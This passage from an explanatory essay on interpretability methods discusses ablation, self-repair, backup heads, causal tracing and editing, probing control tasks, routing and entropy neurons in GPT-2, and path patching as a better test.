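Some self-repair comes from rescaling rather than from a backup. Removing a head tends to shorten the final vector, so the rescaling before the output matrix enlarges whatever remains, including other components' contributions to the right token's score. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this could account for about 30% of self-repair.

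GPT-2 Small also has real backups. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main heads that copy the right name in sentences about two people. The logit difference between the right and wrong names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held those eight heads at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This was less than the 1.11 the backups had added, so other components probably made up for some of the loss.

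Gong and colleagues also proved that scores measured one component at a time in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. They therefore scored each head by how much its ablation effect grew after they removed the three main heads. This score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. That figure fell to 40% when they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the score depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is disrupted.

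Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on after an ablation. They changed a component's activation in steps, on a scale $\lambda$ that is 1 for its original value, −1 for its value on a contrasting prompt, and 0 halfway between. Over this range, the contribution of a later component $r$ often followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

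A component with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight. It opposes the earlier signal even in the intact model, and an ablation only removes that opposition. In GPT-2 Small's circuit for names, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed such a line, all as counterweights.

Amplification can also mislead if C responds gradually to changes in B. Suppose that C in the toy model contributes $1.5(1-b)$. Removing B still leaves a logit of 1.5, so one ablation can't distinguish this gradual response from a switch. But halving B now gives 1.75 instead of 1, and doubling B gives 2.5 instead of 4, so amplification would underestimate B's contribution. When Gong and colleagues removed more of the main heads, the backups' response grew, which fits a gradual response better than a single switch.

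The amount of signal that zero ablation removes also varies. If a neuron's activation is 3 on the original prompt and 1 on the contrasting one, setting it to 0 corresponds to $\lambda = -2$, well past the contrasting prompt's value. If the activations are 1 and −1, zero is halfway between them. Two layers can therefore show different effects partly because the ablation changed them by different amounts.

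Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair is less of a problem for finding circuits than it first appears, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and still stand out when others partly compensate for them. Their argument is reasonable for the strongest components, but it doesn't help to rank layers with similar effects, such as layer 8 and its neighbours.

### Facts that researchers can edit almost anywhere

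In the toy model, a researcher could also raise the right answer's logit to 4 by adding 2 to C's output. This would not show where the original 2 came from.

Experiments on factual knowledge show the same problem. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which MLP to edit when replacing a fact, such as making a model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, edits should work best in layers with a large tracing effect for that fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model, and found almost no such relationship. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

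Edits were over 96% successful on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation in success to explain. But if edits work at nearly every layer, a successful edit is poor evidence of where the fact was stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* also reports that a check on GPT-2 XL supported the main result.

In one version of the experiment, which is close to amplification, the researchers changed the weights to strengthen the right answer instead of replacing it. Across all versions and editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. The researchers suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model has built up in others. They do not conclude that causal tracing is wrong, since the layer that carries a fact can differ from the best layer to change.

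### Information that a model carries but does not use

A probe can succeed because the classifier has learned the task by itself, and not because the model represents the property.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a safeguard called a control task. To check a probe for parts of speech, researchers give every word an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word appears. They then train the same kind of probe on those labels and compare the two accuracies:

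$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on arbitrary labels}$$

The model can't have learned the arbitrary labels, so a probe that predicts them well must be memorising words. If the probe predicts the real labels much better than the arbitrary ones, its result on the real labels is more believable, but the model may still not use the property.

Neuron 2123 in layer 11, the last layer of GPT-2 Small, is easy to interpret but has little effect on the output. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) identified seven other neurons in that layer that are active on most tokens. Neuron 2123 was active 94.7% of the time when none of the seven was active, and 0.5% of the time when all seven were.

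The pattern also predicts how much the layer's MLP matters. Removing the whole MLP raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 16.9% overall. The increase was 43.3% where none of the seven neurons was active and 10.1% where all were. But setting neuron 2123 alone to zero changed perplexity by less than 0.1%, and Balogh calls the neuron "diagnostic, not causal".

In a second study, *Darkness Visible* (2026), Balogh expanded this into a routing program of 27 named neurons, written like computer code, and again called it diagnostic. Setting 20 of these neurons to zero together raised perplexity by 2.1%, so they have some effect as a group. But the program mainly describes what the layer does in a readable form, and most of the layer's effect must come from the other neurons.

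The second study also tested neurons that seemed to store facts. For each of 20 factual prompts, a gradient-based method selected the 20 neurons in layer 11 with the most influence on the answer. It selected many of the same neurons for unrelated facts. Setting the selected neurons to zero raised the right answer's probability by an average of 8 percentage points. This is good evidence that the neurons were not storing the answers, but with so few prompts, it is weaker evidence that their actual function is routing.

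It isn't clear how far these results extend. The two studies differ on how often neuron 2123 is strongly active (6.2% and 11.3% of tokens). Balogh also reports that the pattern did not replicate in GPT-2 Medium, but the evidence comes from neuron 2123 in layer 11 of that model. That layer is only halfway up and need not contain a counterpart to GPT-2 Small's neuron 2123. The second study predicts, but does not test, a similar pattern in the last layer of larger models.

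### Neurons that change confidence

Amplification can also raise the right answer's probability without adding information about the answer. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied "entropy neurons", which make predictions more or less confident while barely changing how the candidate tokens rank.

These neurons write almost entirely in directions that the output matrix ignores. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions out of 768. The neurons have little direct effect on the logits, but they make the final vector longer, and the model then divides by a larger number when it rescales that vector. If $h$ is the vector without the neuron's output and $v$ is that output, at right angles to $h$, every logit shrinks by roughly the same factor:

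$$z'_t \approx z_t \, \frac{\|h\|}{\sqrt{\|h\|^2 + \|v\|^2}}$$

An output half as long as $h$ gives a factor of 0.89. Stolfo and colleagues confirmed the mechanism by removing neurons while holding the rescaling fixed. Holding it fixed did not significantly change how removing 100 random neurons affected the model's predictions, but it made the effect of removing the entropy neurons much smaller.

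Lower confidence can raise the probability of a right answer that starts far behind. Suppose there are only two answers, the right one with a logit of 0 and a wrong one with a logit of 4. If both logits shrink by a tenth, the gap falls from 4 to 3.6 and the right answer's probability rises by 48%, from 0.018 to 0.027, though the wrong answer is still far ahead. With a full vocabulary, a small reduction in confidence raises the probability of any token whose logit is below the probability-weighted average.

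This could explain some of the gains that Akhtar and colleagues found for sums, where the right token started with a very low probability. Stolfo and colleagues studied only the final layer, so they did not test whether neurons in layer 8 can have this effect. Layer 8 could plausibly have it indirectly, by changing the activity of entropy neurons in the final layer. In GPT-2 Small, disabling the attention head L5H1 made a strong entropy neuron in layer 11 much less active on repeated text. To test this explanation, the right token's rank would be more informative than the logit difference, because a pure change in confidence leaves the rank the same but can improve the logit difference, here from −4 to −3.6.

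Four of the entropy neurons in layer 11 (584, 2123, 2378 and 2910) are also in Balogh's routing program, so the two labels may describe the same behaviour. Five of the routing neurons, including 2123 and 2910, produce 54% of the MLP output's size when neuron 2123 is strongly active, but removing them raises perplexity by only 0.2%. One would expect this if the neurons write mostly in directions that the unembedding matrix maps close to zero.

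### When removing a concept makes it more distinct

An ablation can even have the opposite effect to the one intended. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, studied 17 concepts, including negation, causation, plurality and sentiment, in 29 models. For each concept, Henry took about 250 pairs of sentences with and without it and found the direction between the two groups' average activations. Henry then removed that direction at selected layers and measured how separate the groups still were at the last layer:

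$$S = \frac{\text{distance between the two averages}}{\text{typical spread within a group}}$$

Removing the direction should lower $S$, but $S$ rose for 12 of the 17 concepts in GPT-2 Small and for 10 in GPT-2 Medium. It did not rise for any concept in the other 27 models, which include GPT-2 Large and XL. The problem is therefore limited to the two smaller GPT-2 sizes, although Henry describes it as an effect of the GPT-2 family. Small size or few layers can't be the whole reason, because Pythia-160M and OPT-125M, which have 12 layers like GPT-2 Small, were not affected.

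Henry does not establish why $S$ rose. The ablation may have reduced the spread by a larger proportion than the distance. If the distance falls from 10 to 8 and the spread from 5 to 3, $S$ rises from 2 to about 2.7 even though the averages are closer together. The study also didn't measure whether the models' answers changed, so a higher $S$ need not mean that GPT-2 became better at using the concept.

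Another of Henry's results shows why a large effect doesn't necessarily make a layer special. In 94.5% of cases, removing a concept just after its direction had settled seemed to work better than removing it at a similar depth. But Henry had removed it from an average of 2.57 layers in the first condition and only one in the second. With equal numbers of layers, the figure fell from 94.5% to 53.3%, no better than chance.

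### What better tests can repair

Path patching deals with much of the compensation problem. In the toy model, a researcher can remove B's direct contribution to the output while C still receives the original signal. C then stays inactive, and the logit falls by the full 2. The same method shows that A affects the answer only through B. Rushing and Nanda recommend path patching, or holding the final rescaling fixed, to keep a model closer to its normal state during an intervention. However, holding the rescaling fixed also hides most of the effect of entropy neurons.

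Tests of sufficiency and necessity can reveal backups that a circuit leaves out. A and B are sufficient for the toy model's normal answer, since together they give a logit of 2. But removing B lowers the logit by 2 in this two-layer circuit and by only 0.5 in the full model. Gong and colleagues measure how incomplete a circuit is by the gap between two such drops. Here the gap is 1.5, and adding C to the circuit reduces it to zero.

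In GPT-2 Small, the gap for the main name circuit was 0.47. Adding the eight heads that Gong and colleagues' method ranked highest reduced it to 0.24, while adding eight random heads gave a gap of 0.50. But a small gap doesn't prove that the circuit is the right one. Another selection method reduced the gap to 0.18, but removing the heads it chose matched the effect of removing the known backups less closely.

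Agreement between methods is most useful when the methods have different weaknesses. In the toy model, amplification and ablation both give A and B equal importance, so their agreement adds little. The logit lens can distinguish A from B, because the right answer has no advantage after A and an advantage of 2 after B. If amplification and the lens both pointed to the same layer of GPT-2, that would be better evidence that the layer produces the answer than agreement between amplification and ablation.

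Even this would not show what each layer computes. If A did the whole addition, in a form the logit lens can't read, and B only converted the result into a logit, then amplification, ablation, path patching and the lens would all give the same results as before.

Researchers could tell the two cases apart by inserting A's output from "20 + 83 =" into the model's run on "47 + 83 =". The answer would stay at 130 if A only copies the second number, but change to 103 if A has already added the numbers. Inserting A's output from "47 + 52 =" instead should change the answer to 99 in both cases, which would confirm that the model uses A's output. GPT-2 Medium gets too few sums right for this test, but researchers could run it layer by layer on the GPT-2 XL that Zhou and colleagues trained to add.
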